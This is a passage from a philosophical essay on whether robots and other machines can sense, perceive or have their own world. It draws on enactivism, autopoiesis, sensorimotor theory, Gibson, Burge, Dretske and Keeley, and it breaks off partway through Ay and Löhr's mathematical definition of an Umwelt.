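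In their view, learning does not make a robot autonomous. Its self-organisation begins with a collection of parts and a program, and a person starts the process, sets its goal and evaluates it. An organism is a viable whole from its single-cell stage until it dies. It takes in the materials it needs and gets rid of the rest, while a robot needs no such materials and takes none in. They conclude that a system without autonomy cannot be given it from outside.

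That conclusion is too strong. The first living cells presumably arose from nonliving matter, so autonomy must have appeared at some point where there was none. Ziemke and Sharkey could reply that nobody put autonomy into those cells, but this would rule out only some ways of making an autonomous machine.

The third premise has a more serious problem. A cricket does not need to mate to stay alive, and walking towards a male may expose her to predators. Ziemke and Sharkey say that the behaviour has meaning for the cricket "or its species", but if the task belongs to the species, it came to the individual cricket from outside, through the survival of her ancestors' offspring. Feeding would have been a safer example, because a cricket must eat to stay alive.

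Another argument contrasts the bodies of animals and robots. An animal's nervous system consists of living cells like the rest of it, and its brain keeps track of the body through constant signals from muscles and joints. A robot's body, on this view, only supplies its program with input and carries out its commands. This overstates the difference in signals, because many robots measure the positions of their own joints. But a robot's arm does not depend on its program to keep it from decaying, whereas an animal's muscles die if its heart and lungs fail.

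Ziemke tests these conclusions on an imaginary robot that looks like a child and learns the names of family members, their dog and household objects. The linguist Jordan Zlatev had argued that such a robot might come to mean what it says if it had a suitable body, took part in social life and developed its skills one by one, as children do. Ziemke then imagines the robot learning words from the neighbours' children without the family's knowledge, and perhaps going to school, which makes it hard to insist that the words have meaning only for its designers and owners.

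Ziemke still denies that they mean anything to the robot. He relies partly on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules for matching symbols. Searle argued that putting the rules inside a robot would not produce understanding, though Ziemke admits that others disagree. His second reason is that the robot consists of a lifeless body and a program, neither of which produces or maintains the other. He doesn't rule out artificial minds, but he thinks their builders should first try to make systems that produce themselves. Such minds would probably be very unlike ours.

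### Autopoiesis

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea of a self-producing system, whose organisation they called autopoiesis. Such a system continually produces the parts and the boundary that make it up. It keeps its own organisation steady while its materials are replaced, whereas a thermostat keeps a temperature steady. Cars and robots are allopoietic, which means that they produce something other than themselves, and some other process produces their parts.

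De Loor, Manac'h and Tisseau (2009), in *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the idea with a minimal cell. Its membrane encloses a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction. The catalyst cannot cross the membrane, but raw material can enter. The catalyst turns this material into new pieces of membrane, which fill any holes. If the repairs stop, the catalyst leaks out through the holes and the cell can no longer make membrane.

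Varela and later enactive philosophers saw autopoiesis, or self-production, as the beginning of a point of view. An autopoietic system separates itself from its surroundings, which can then be good or bad for it. Ezequiel Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, objected that a system either keeps its organisation or loses it, so autopoiesis alone does not explain how conditions could be better or worse for the system while it survives.

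Suppose two cells each have 10 units of stored energy and use 1 unit a minute. One is in a rich spot and takes in 1.5 units a minute, so its store grows. The other is in a poor spot and takes in 0.5 units a minute, so it has 20 minutes to live. For now, both are producing themselves successfully. If neither cell responds to changes in its store, an observer can see that one is doing better, but the difference doesn't affect what either cell does.

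Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system regulates itself, and its relation to its surroundings, according to whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of its survival. In the example, an adaptive cell in the poor spot would move on or slow its consumption before the 20 minutes were up. Evan Thompson (2011) accepts the correction and concludes that bare autopoiesis is not enough even to make something recognisably alive.

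Self-production and adaptivity together allow what enactivists call sense-making, which is evaluating one's surroundings by their bearing on one's own continued existence. Thompson's example is bacteria that swim up a gradient of sucrose, ordinary table sugar. The process has four steps:

1. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself, which takes energy and materials.
2. Sugar supplies both, so more sugar is better for it than less.
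3. The bacterium tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so it drifts towards the sugar.
4. It therefore tends to end up where it can go on rebuilding itself.

A chemist can describe sucrose molecules completely without mentioning food, because sucrose is food only for something that can live on it. In this sense, by living on sucrose, a bacterium gives it a significance that it does not have for the glass dish, whether or not anyone interprets the bacterium's behaviour.

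The third step is weaker than it looks. The biologist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot feed on, including a close relative of the sugar galactose, and ignores some it can feed on. Its receptors respond to a molecule's shape, not its food value. One could therefore say that the bacterium registers a shape, and that the connection with food lies only in the history that gave it those receptors.

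Enactivists have two answers to the objection that bacteria sometimes swim towards useless molecules. First, a system can make mistakes only if there is something for it to get right, so a bacterium that does this has failed by the standard of its own needs. Second, some of its receptors respond more directly to those needs. For example, the *E. coli* receptor Aer responds to changes in the cell's own energy production.

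Adaptivity may even require a cell to detect chemicals through receptors rather than only through their effects on its metabolism. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that norms first arise in metabolism, the chemistry by which a cell maintains itself, but that adaptivity also requires a regulatory subsystem partly decoupled from the rest. This makes sense, because a bacterium that could respond to hunger only once its metabolism slowed would often respond too late. But when the regulator is partly separate from metabolism, its responses can fail to match what the cell needs. If so, adaptivity requires some gap between registering a chemical and being nourished by it, and finding that gap in a robot would not by itself show that the robot cannot sense.

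Sense-making does not imply feeling. Thompson notes in *Could all life be sentient* that the ability to respond to a stimulus is conceptually different from the ability to feel, unless the response is to something pleasant or unpleasant. He approaches the question of whether all life is sentient through the enactive claim that life and mind must be explained with the same concepts, including individuality, agency and value. That claim makes the bacterium a plausible candidate for sentience, but showing that it feels anything would require a further argument.

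### An Umwelt without biology

In *UMWELTS and Artificial Devices*, the engineer Ricardo Gudwin answers Emmeche by rewriting the definition of an Umwelt. Emmeche's version refers to an animal, its species-specific sense organs and its biological needs. Gudwin replaces these with a system, its sensing and acting devices and its internal objectives. Under his definition robots can have an Umwelt, and he thinks the concept loses none of its power.

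Gudwin illustrates the Umwelt with a system that stands among red and green boxes and can detect only green. The green boxes are its Umwelt. They exist whether or not the system does, so he rejects Emmeche's view that the subject constructs its own Umwelt. He believes Emmeche confused the Umwelt with the system's internal representation of it. Every robot with sensors has an Umwelt, but some, such as Brooks's robots, store no representation of it.

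Gudwin is right that a list of what a system can detect is different from the model it builds. But his example leaves out objectives, which his own definition mentions, and he says that only a system's sensors determine its Umwelt. By that test, a thermostat's Umwelt is the temperature of the room, and having an Umwelt amounts to being able to register something. This use of the word is coherent, but it doesn't address Emmeche's question, which was about an experienced world.

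Gudwin's remarks about objectives pose a greater problem for the biological view. He says that an autonomous agent needs objectives as well as an Umwelt, and that its objectives can be as simple as living and making copies of itself or as specific as performing a service for people. Natural selection encoded an organism's objectives, and a designer encodes a robot's. A bacterium did not choose to need sugar, so if a norm from outside cannot be a system's own, it is unclear why the bacterium's norms belong to it.

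### Norms from evolution and norms from training

The comparison is especially close for trained systems. Evolution shaped the bacterium's receptors by eliminating bacteria with worse ones. Training shapes a network's weights by changing those that lead to errors, and artificial evolution eliminates whole controllers. People also keep successful models in use and withdraw others. If a history of selection were enough to give a system its own norms, many machines would have them.

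Enactivists reply that the bacterium's norms do not depend on its history. It needs sugar because it will fall apart without energy, and the same would be true of a bacterium that had just formed by chance and had no ancestors. Selection explains why bacteria have useful receptors, but not why starving is bad for a particular bacterium. By contrast, a network that mislabels a dog goes on existing as before. If its trainers rewarded it for calling dogs cats, "cat" would become the correct answer and nothing else about its situation would change.

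This reply also answers part of the charge against Emmeche, who simply assumed a living subject. On the enactive account, self-production and adaptive regulation make something a subject, and researchers can look for both in a laboratory. It remains disputable whether these processes are enough to make anything matter to the bacterium. Someone could accept every fact about its chemistry and still hold that falling apart just happens to it, as evaporation happens to a puddle. The best enactive response is that the bacterium, unlike the puddle, acts in ways that keep it from starving.

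Mating crickets and honeybees remain a problem if relevance means bearing on one's own survival. A mammal intruding on the hive surely matters to a worker bee, but she usually dies if she stings it. By this definition, the intruder is relevant to her mainly as something to avoid.

Enactivists can extend the account by treating the colony as the system whose survival counts, or by allowing norms that come from something other than metabolism. De Loor and colleagues list design principles for enactive AI, due to Tom Froese and Ziemke, that take the second approach. An artificial agent should generate, or at least be able to change, both its own identity as a system and its sensorimotor identity, roughly the pattern of perceiving and acting that it keeps up. It should also actively regulate its interactions with its environment in relation to some limit on its viability. Di Paolo and Thompson,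 in *The Enactive Approach*, acknowledge that later enactive ideas extend the theory of autopoiesis and perhaps even depart from it. Other enactivists, who explain perception by the perceiver's grasp of how movement changes sensory input, do not require self-production.

Each extension covers crickets and bees but makes robots harder to exclude. If a self-sustaining habit can be a source of norms, a robot might acquire such a habit without having a metabolism. Researchers have also built agents with simulated needs, such as a store of energy that runs down. It is easier to judge whether such a need is real by considering what happens to the agent when the need isn't met. A robot with a flat battery stops, but its parts are still there a year later and it can be recharged, whereas adding sugar does not revive a bacterium that has starved to death.

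### Evaluating oneself and having one's own criteria

Rafiee and Sutton separate two questions that people in the dispute over norms tend to conflate: whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the criteria for success come from the agent or from somebody else. They apply both questions to the main approaches in AI.

| Kind of system | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Where do the criteria come from? |
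|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | No; it needs labels from people | The labels |
| Symbolic planner | Only by checking whether it has met a stated goal | The goal people give it |
| Control system | Yes, by its distance from a target at each moment | The target people set |
| Reinforcement learning agent | Yes, by the results of whole sequences of actions | The reward function people write |
| Agent that rewards itself for learning | Yes, for example by how much its predictions improve | Partly its own experience, though not its need to maintain itself |

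The first test is easy to pass. A thermostat passes it because it registers how far the room is from its set temperature. Reinforcement learning goes further, because an agent can learn that an action was bad even if the harm came much later. Almost everything that enactivists care about depends on the second test. On that test, Rafiee and Sutton find that no current approach has full autonomy in the enactive sense, which requires norms that arise from the agent's own organisation.

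Their verdict on large language models is more doubtful. They group these models with supervised learning, arguing that they imitate patterns in human text and cannot evaluate their outputs without external signals. But developers now commonly add reinforcement learning after training on human text, and a model that writes a program can run it, detect an error and correct it. The program's result is an external signal, but so is the concentration of sugar around a bacterium. Such models therefore seem to belong further down the table on the first question. The models' position on the second question does not change, since developers still decide what counts as success.

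Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, but mention battery charge, intact hardware and learned skills as candidates. These would lead to very different machines. A robot that protects its battery has something like hunger, while a program that protects its skills might have no particular body to maintain. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly that enactive concepts such as sense-making are rich in theory but hard to model, measure or build into AI systems.

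### Meaning that depends on people

De Loor and colleagues respond to this difficulty by treating enaction as a metaphor for designing AI, not as a description of what an artificial system could be. They do so because they consider first-hand experience, consciousness and an "own-world", their term for an Umwelt, to be "without a doubt inaccessible, if not absurd" for machines.

In enactive theory, an organism changes its environment, which then changes the organism, much as walkers wear a path that later walkers follow. De Loor and colleagues complain that builders of robots and artificial life usually concentrate on the agent and neglect changes in its environment. They also warn that a machine left to develop alone in a virtual world might come to make distinctions that are useless or unintelligible to its users. They propose including people in the environment, so that a person guides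 the machine's development and the two build up relevant meanings together.

Ziemke and Sharkey describe a robot experiment by Luc Steels and Paul Vogt that illustrates this worry. When two robots met, they turned on the spot to scan the room, agreed on something to attend to, such as a nearby box, and compared their words for it. If neither had a word, they invented one. A shared vocabulary gradually spread through the group, but the robots used it only for labelling. On Uexküll's view, a sign guides what a creature does, so these words meant nothing to the robots. To address this, De Loor and colleagues would add a person who wanted the box fetched.

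Recent enactive work on language models starts from participatory sense-making, in which two or more agents together create meaning that none could have created alone. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes prompting a model as this kind of participatory act. On this account, the model has no intentionality of its own and no autonomy in the biological sense, but it takes part through responses shaped by its training and the user's prompts. Any attitude the output seems to express belongs to the interaction rather than to a subject inside the machine.

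*Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) is more cautious. It denies that talking with a language model is the participatory sense-making that people engage in with one another. It calls such conversation "susceptive" sense-making, which is still distributed between person and machine, and suggests that reading a novel may have something in common with it. A novel can change what a reader notices and cares about even though nothing matters to the novel. If participatory sense-making requires at least two sense-makers, as the enactive definition suggests, a model with no stake in the conversation cannot be one of them.

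The same reasoning applies to machines with cameras. When a household robot recognises a cup and brings it to a man, the cup matters because he is thirsty. If the robot brought him a vase instead, he would still be thirsty, but the robot would be no worse off unless he responded to the mistake.

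## Accounts on which a machine could sense without being alive

Many enactivists deny that a robot senses anything if its mistakes have no consequences for it. Other theorists set conditions that a system could meet without a metabolism and with nothing at stake. These conditions concern what the system can do with its input or what its internal states are for.

### Mastering how movement changes input

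O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world rather than producing an inner picture. The exploration is visual because of its sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which movement changes sensory input. The image on the retina shifts when the eyes turn, expands when the body moves forward, and goes blank during a blink. Blinking does not change sounds, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other.

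O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to a team of engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic. A sea monster mixes up the cables, so the lights and levers on the control panel no longer make sense. By pressing buttons and watching what changes, the engineers can work out which lights belong to the cameras and which to the robot arms. The brain is in a similar position, because nothing about a nerve impulse marks it as coming from the eye.

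A straight line shows how much a system can learn in this way. As the eye moves along a very long line, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors, but the pattern of stimulation changes if the eye moves off the line. This would be true even if the fibres of the optic nerve were scrambled, so a system, including a camera on a motorised mount, could detect straightness without information about how its own sensor is laid out.

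The argument has three steps:

1. The signals from the eye and the ear are alike in kind, so the signals alone do not explain why seeing differs from hearing.
2. The ways in which the signals change with movement do differ.
3. Therefore, seeing consists in exploring with a mastery of the visual contingencies.

The third step goes further than the first two. Perhaps the brain uses contingencies to find out which signals are visual, and seeing is something else. After all, once the engineers have found the camera's screen, they can watch it without pressing the buttons.

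### The missile and the perceiver

A guided missile has some mastery of how its movements change its input. When it turns left, the image of the aircraft it is chasing shifts to the right, and it steers accordingly. Degenaar and O'Regan (2015), in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, say that such a missile can "sense" its target. They take a sensing capacity to be attunement to how possible movements would change the input, and the missile shows this attunement by responding correctly when the aircraft swerves.

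They do not think the missile perceives the aircraft, because a perceiver can use its sensing capacities in many situations and express them in many kinds of behaviour. A woman who sees a red cup can point to it, name its colour, reach for it or walk around it, whereas the missile can only steer. Conscious perception requires more, since people can drive a familiar road with their minds elsewhere. For full consciousness, what the perceiver detects must also be available for planning, thought and, in typical adults, speech.

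Degenaar and O'Regan admit that they cannot draw a precise line between perceivers and other systems. Their account therefore settles the question for the missile and for people, but not for a delivery robot that avoids pedestrians, waits at crossings and answers questions about what its camera shows.

### The case against requiring life

Degenaar and O'Regan accept that being alive may help to explain how animals come to perceive, but they deny that life is part of what perceiving is. In the same way, scaffolding may be necessary for building a stone bridge without being part of the bridge. To test this distinction, they imagine two systems.

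Someone who thinks experience requires autopoiesis, or self-production, has to credit a hypothetical living missile with perceptual experience and deny it to a hypothetical sophisticated robot. The missile has a simple metabolism, can only track targets, and gets nutrients according to how well it tracks them. The robot walks, talks, responds to people's emotions and writes papers about the mystery of its own consciousness, but it runs on batteries, cannot rebuild itself and eventually wears out.

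Degenaar and O'Regan favour the opposite verdicts. They argue that people learn to talk about seeing from what others do and say, not from facts about metabolism, so it would be odd to have to check whether the robot has a metabolism before deciding whether it sees. They concede that this argument relies on a controversial view of consciousness, on which experience cannot be independent of everything a system says and does. The argument will not persuade a reader who thinks that a system could talk perfectly and have no experience at all.

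Netland (2022), in *The lived, living, and behavioral sense of perception*, replies that some critics have misdescribed enactivism. Enactivists require adaptive autonomy, which is Di Paolo's adaptivity in any network of processes that depend on one another and would each break down alone. Metabolism is one such network. A smoker's habit can be another, because finding the lighter and lighting the cigarette belong to a pattern of skills that keeps itself going even though it harms the smoker's health. On this view, a robot would not need a metabolism to sense.

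Netland's main objection is that sensorimotor theory leaves out the meaning that things have for a perceiver. A footballer, for example, sees a ball rolling towards her as a chance to score. Degenaar and O'Regan had suggested that tendencies to act might capture part of this meaning, such as the tendency to comfort a friend on seeing that she is sad. Netland answers that mentioning the tendency doesn't explain it, since people are inclined to comfort a friend because of how the friend's sadness affects them.

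This objection succeeds against a bare list of tendencies, but it may not succeed against a rich pattern of them. Caring about a friend also means noticing her mood sooner, dropping other plans and worrying about her the next day. A defender of the theory could say that being affected by her sadness consists in all of this.

The two sides disagree less about machines than they first appear to. Netland thinks that a robot designed to imitate a perceiver does not perceive, because its existence does not depend on how it acts. Yet he also says that if an artificial system consistently showed the full structure of perceptual behaviour for a long time, we would need very good reasons to deny that it perceived. It would then also meet the behavioural criteria for adaptive autonomy. So both sides might end up accepting that the talking robot perceives. But Netland has to explain how a very good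 imitation of perception differs from actual perception. If behaviour does not reveal the difference, he will have to examine the robot's internal organisation, as his opponents complained.

### Does mastery mean inner knowledge?

Some enactivists object to the word "mastery". Hutto (2005), in *Knowing what?*, sympathises with sensorimotor theory but argues that its talk of mastery and knowledge brings back the inner representations it was supposed to replace. O'Regan and Noë write, for instance, that if the retina did not signal a smear during a rapid eye movement, the brain would have to assume that the person was not seeing. Assuming requires knowing that something is the case, which is different from having a skill.

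Hutto compares the contingencies to the law of gravity. A physicist can describe a falling rock with an equation, and an engineer can describe how a missile's input changes as it turns, without supposing that the rock has mastered the equation or that the missile knows anything about the changes. Hutto accepts that the character of experience depends on such regularities but drops the claim that the perceiver knows them.

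Degenaar and O'Regan compare perceiving to riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps her balance in wind and on rough roads, and they think it unhelpful to describe this as using an inner representation. The comparison answers Hutto but makes the theory's condition harder to apply to machines. A missile with a fixed steering rule has mastery if mastery is only appropriate behaviour, but not if mastery requires a learned model of how movement changes input. Under the stricter requirement, Chrisley and Parthemore's robot dog has some mastery, because it stored an expectation for each turn of its head. But mastery would then depend on an inner model, which the theory's supporters wanted to avoid.

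### Gibson's perceptual systems

In *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems* (1966), the American psychologist James J. Gibson argued that perceiving is active. He distinguished receptors, which respond to whatever reaches them, from perceptual systems, which seek out information. On his account, the visual system consists of two eyes that move, the head that turns them, and the body that can walk closer for a better look.

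Gibson also separated stimulation from information. Thick fog stimulates the eye, but the light is the same from every direction and so carries no information about the surroundings. In a furnished room, the light varies with direction, depending on the surfaces it came from. A perceiver who moves can pick up what changes in the light and what stays constant.

A later example, due to the psychologist David Lee, shows how much a moving perceiver can get from the light. Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres a second towards a post that is half a metre wide and 10 metres away. For small angles, the width of the post in the camera's view, measured in radians, is about its real width divided by its distance:

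- The angle is 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05 radians, or just under 3 degrees.
- The angle grows at 0.5 × 2 ÷ 10² = 0.01 radians a second.
- Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5 seconds.

Five seconds is also how long the robot will take to travel 10 metres at that speed. The post's width cancels out, so the robot can work out when it will hit the post without knowing the post's size or distance, or its own speed, as long as that speed stays constant.

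Gibson called this kind of perception direct because it does not use poorer data to infer facts such as distance. David Marr, a founder of computational research on vision, objected in *Vision* (1982) that Gibson had greatly underestimated how hard it is to detect such patterns. Finding the edges of the post in a noisy image takes a lot of computation. This disagreement is more about how a machine picks up information than about whether it does.

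Gibson thought that perceivers also detect affordances, which are what the surroundings offer them. A chair affords sitting to an adult, and a low kerb affords crossing to a robot with large wheels but not to one with small wheels. If affordances depend only on a body and its abilities, a robot can respond to them without needs. But Gibson said that surroundings offer things to an animal for good or ill. A strict reader could therefore argue that affordances must be relevant to the perceiver, and that the kerb offers the robot nothing because crossing it does the robot no good.

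### What embodied accounts now look for in AI

Ideas from Gibson and Noë also appear in Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a survey of theories of consciousness led from Google DeepMind. They list eight features that would count as evidence of consciousness in an AI system if accounts based on the interaction of body and environment are right. Three of the features correspond closely to the theories above:

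- The system's actions continuously change its sensory input, and its input guides its actions.
- It has learned how its actions change its input, and is surprised when the pattern breaks.
- It perceives its surroundings as possibilities for action by its own particular body.

Chandaria and colleagues also list a stable viewpoint, exposure to real physical constraints such as delay and noise, some ability to shape its own ways of sensing and acting, interaction with other agents, and a history of development. They do not treat any of these as strictly necessary. On autonomy, they note that genuine autopoiesis might require something like an artificial organism, and suggest the lower standard of being able to discover new sensory strategies and ways to act.

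Chandaria and colleagues conclude that language models have no sensorimotor coupling, while robots come closer but often have only an impoverished form of it. Their conclusion about language models is too simple for those that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and moving a cursor, since each click changes the next screenshot. Chandaria and colleagues could reply that a screen lacks the resistance of a physical world, because they doubt that programmed constraints are enough.

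Since these features are meant as evidence of consciousness, a robot could lack most of them and still sense in Degenaar and O'Regan's weaker meaning of the word. The surprise feature is the easiest to test. An engineer could swap the wires to a robot's left and right wheels and check whether the robot detects that its camera image is moving the wrong way.

### Burge and perceptual constancy

None of these accounts specifies what a system must do with its input to perceive an object rather than just react to it. The philosopher Tyler Burge offers a more definite criterion in *Origins of Objectivity*, which describes perception as "a sensory capacity for objectified representation" and contrasts it with the sensory registration of information. On his account, a perceptual state, unlike one that merely registers something, attributes a property to something in the surroundings and can be accurate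 or inaccurate. In *Perception*, Burge also separates perceiving from sensing, so his "sensing" is closer to what registering means here.

Burge distinguishes perceiving from merely receiving inputs by perceptual constancy, the capacity to track one property while the stimulation it causes varies. Size is the simplest case. An object of height *h* at distance *d* spans a visual angle of 2 × arctan(*h* ÷ 2*d*). In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, its image is 1,000 × *h* ÷ *d* pixels tall.

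| Object | Distance | Visual angle | Height in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 1.8 m tall | 5 m | 20.4° | 360 pixels |
| Adult, 1.8 m tall | 10 m | 10.3° | 180 pixels |
| Child, 0.9 m tall | 5 m | 10.3° | 180 pixels |

When the adult's distance doubles, the visual angle roughly halves, but the adult does not appear to shrink to the size of a child. In the last two rows, the adult at 10 metres and the child at 5 metres produce the same angle, so no system can recover height from the angle alone. A system must also take account of distance, for example by comparing the views from two eyes.

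A system with size constancy would have to treat an adult as 1.8 metres tall whether near or far, and a child as half that. A classifier that outputs "person" for both a large and a small image of someone has discarded size, which is not the same as constancy. Measurements are needed to determine whether trained networks have anything like size constancy.

Burge's condition requires little intelligence. Schwarz, summarising the book in *Review of Tyler Burge*, points out that a perceiver needs neither language nor knowledge of what makes something the object it is. According to *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity*, Burge takes perceptual psychology to show that infants and many animals perceive.

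On Burge's account, a robot with a depth sensor might seem to qualify easily as a perceiver. To estimate a person's height, it measures a distance of 10 metres, counts 180 pixels and calculates 180 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1.8 metres. If a reflection makes the sensor read 5 metres, the robot gets 0.9 metres and is wrong about the person, not just about its own input. Critics may doubt that one multiplication turns registering into perceiving. A defender of Burge could reply that a perceiver must use such results throughout its behaviour, but that adds a breadth condition like Degenaar and O'Regan's.

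The criterion also has to exclude simple forms of compensation. *E. coli*, for example, adjusts its sensitivity so that it responds in much the same way to a given percentage rise in a nutrient whether the nutrient is scarce or plentiful. Burge could say that the bacterium is adjusting to the concentration at its own surface and does not track a property of any object. That seems right, but it means the criterion depends on a prior distinction between adjusting to a signal and tracking its source.

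### Dretske and the function of a state

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a condition for representation that simple instruments can meet. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), he argued that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state indicates whatever it reliably depends on. The needle of a fuel gauge depends on both the fuel level and the current in a wire, so it indicates both. It represents only the fuel level because its function is to indicate that level.

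Functions explain how a representation can be wrong. If a wire breaks and a fuel gauge's needle drops to "empty" when the tank is full, the needle no longer indicates the fuel level. It still has the function of indicating it, so it misrepresents the level.

Hutto's discussion of the missile shows why purpose matters. O'Regan and Noë had said that even a broken guidance system has "a kind of ineffectual mastery" of its contingencies. Hutto asks why we should not say instead that it has perfectly good mastery of different contingencies, the ones that fit its odd behaviour. A description of what the system does cannot show that it is failing. It counts as failing only because it is supposed to hit aircraft, and we know this because people built it for that purpose. Lungs can also fail, but the standard for them comes from biology.

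People give a gauge its function and can change it. Since air pressure falls with height, a barometer can be used as an altimeter if someone prints metres on its dial. The needle moves exactly as before, but it now represents height instead of pressure. Dretske called functions of this kind conventional. The metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms and switches off the heating, also has a conventional function, because people gave it that job. He thought that mental representation depends instead on natural functions, which come from evolution or from an individual's learning.

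Natural functions can be hard to specify. Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, following the field takes them down into water with little oxygen, where they thrive. If an experimenter reverses the field with a bar magnet, they swim up towards oxygen that can kill them. The bacteria have made a mistake if the function of the magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

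Training makes it even harder to say whether a function belongs to the machine or to its makers. The two pixels in Husbands's triangle robot acquired their function because they indicated something useful for the task, without anyone assigning it to them. This is close to how Dretske thought learning produces natural functions. The researchers did choose the task, but breeders also bred bloodhounds for their ability to follow a scent, and a bloodhound's sense of smell is still its own. The comparison is imperfect, because smell already served the bloodhound's ancestors before anyone bred them.

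In a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a living person. If functions depend on history, none of the copy's states has a natural function, because the copy has no history of evolution or learning. Dretske accepted that it would have no experiences. Degenaar and O'Regan hold instead that a person who had come into existence a minute ago would have experiences as vivid as anyone else's. The same disagreement would arise over a robot whose weights matched those of a trained robot by chance.

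Burge rejects any attempt to explain representation by function. *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity* reports that he denies representation can be replaced by reliable causation, information processing or even correlation that serves a purpose. One reason to agree with him is that a response can be useful without being accurate. A rabbit that bolts at every shadow is usually wrong about foxes but may live longer than a more accurate rabbit. Dretske could reply that the rabbit's detector has the function of indicating foxes even if it does so badly, but he would then have to explain why this is its function when false alarms are so useful to the rabbit.

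### Giving a robot a new sense

If a machine can sense, adding a sensor might seem to give it another sense. Keeley (2013) recalls trying in 2002 to revive philosophers' interest in what separates one sense from another, in people and in other animals. Many animals have senses that people lack. Keeley describes one of these, electroreception, which lets many fishes perceive the world through electricity. The physiologist Johannes Müller suggested an electrical sense in the 1830s, but scientists lacked enough evidence for it until the 1960s.

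People cannot say how electroreception feels, so Keeley did not define senses by how they feel. As Gray (2012) explains, he turned to neuroethologists, who study the neural basis of natural behaviour, and looked at how they distinguish senses. This gave him four criteria, all of which a genuine sense must meet. Suppose an engineer fits a robot lawnmower with a magnetometer, a chip that measures magnetic fields, to help it keep a straight course:

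- **Physics.** There must be a kind of physical energy to detect. The Earth's magnetic field qualifies.
- **Neurobiology.** There must be a sense organ with suitable connections to the nervous system. A chip wired to the mower's controller is the obvious equivalent, if a machine can have an equivalent.
- **Behaviour.** The system must be able to act on differences in that energy. The mower passes if holding a magnet beside it changes its course. It fails if the chip only fills a log for the engineer to download.
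- **Dedication.** Evolution or development must have given the organ this role. A newly fitted chip has a role only in the engineer's plan, but a controller that learned over several weeks to steer by it would have a stronger claim.

Dedication rules out accidental sensitivity. People can tell a charged battery from a flat one by touching it with the tongue, but this doesn't give them an electrical sense. Similarly, some phone cameras pick up the infrared flashes of a television remote control, although nobody designed them to.

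Ross's *Common sense about qualities and senses* (2007) calls Keeley's proposal a form of eliminativism because it replaces the everyday idea of a sense with a scientific one. Keeley has become less strict, and in *'Making Sense of the Senses' Redux* he treats the biological account as one of many related explanations of the senses. In any case, his criteria distinguish between the senses of something that already senses, so they can show that the magnetometer would be a separate sense for the mower, but not that the mower has any senses at all.

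### The accounts compared

In the table, "own" marks a verdict that the account's author gives, and "inferred" marks one that follows from applying the account's condition to the system. Gibson's entries are all inferred because his account is about animals.

| System | Sensorimotor theory | Gibson | Burge | Dretske |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | At most a minimal sensing capacity; not a perceiver (inferred) | No; it does not explore (inferred) | Registers only (inferred) | Represents temperature, with a function people gave it (own) |
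| Guided missile | Senses its target but does not perceive it (own) | Partly; it steers by what it picks up, but for a single task (inferred) | Registers only, if it just follows a bright spot (inferred) | Represents the target's direction, with a function people gave it (inferred) |
| Robot lawnmower | Senses obstacles in a limited way; not a perceiver (inferred) | Partly; it finds obstacles by moving, but does not seek a better view of them (inferred) | Registers only, unless it tracks stable properties of objects (inferred) | Represents bumps and low charge, with functions people gave it (inferred) |
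| Image classifier | No; it cannot move (inferred) | No; other people choose its pictures (inferred) | Undecided without tests of constancy (inferred) | Represents kinds of object; training may have given some states functions nobody chose (inferred) |
| Bacterium | Senses, but its range is too narrow for perceiving (inferred) | Partly; it samples its surroundings by swimming (inferred) | Registers only (inferred) | Represents, with a natural function (own for magnetic bacteria, inferred for *E. coli*) |

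## Mathematical definitions of a system's own world

Many of the verdicts on thermostats, missiles and lawnmowers depend on words such as "mastery" and "function", and philosophers disagree about where those words stop applying. A mathematical definition must at least be exact, so anyone who can describe a device in enough detail can calculate whether it qualifies. But describing the device involves choices, and some of them determine whether it qualifies.

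### Merging what an agent cannot tell apart

Ay and Löhr (2015), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, turn Uexküll's functional circle into a loop with four parts. The agent's sensors respond to the state of the world. The agent's internal state changes in response to the sensors and drives its actuators, such as wheels or muscles. The actuators help determine the world's next state. Each link is a set of probabilities, so the model can include noisy sensors as well as perfect ones.

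The world in this loop is the world as an outside observer describes it. Two of its states may look different to the observer but have the same effect on the agent. Ay and Löhr merge such states into one class. They call a set of world states a distinction if knowing the class is enough to tell whether the world is in that set. For example, if an agent's classes are "warm", "cool" and "cold", then "not warm" is also one of its distinctions. The agent's Umwelt is the collection of all its distinctions. This collection is a σ-algebra, which means that it contains the negation of each distinction and any combination of distinctions by "or".

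An agent can sometimes separate two states that look alike now by acting and checking its sensors again. One way to include these further distinctions is to build up the collection in rounds:

1. Start with the distinctions that the present sensor reading reveals.
2. For each action and each set already in the collection, ask how likely the action is to bring the world into that set. If the answer differs between two starting states, they are now distinct.
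3. Repeat the second step with the new sets until it adds nothing.

In symbols, β describes how the sensor responds to the world, and αₐ(w; B) is the probability that action a takes the world from state w into the set B. With σ(…) for the smallest σ-algebra that the items in brackets generate, the recursion is:

- D₀ = σ(β)
- Dₙ = σ(αₐ(·; B) for every action a and every B in Dₙ₋₁)
- D = σ(D₀ ∪ D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ …)

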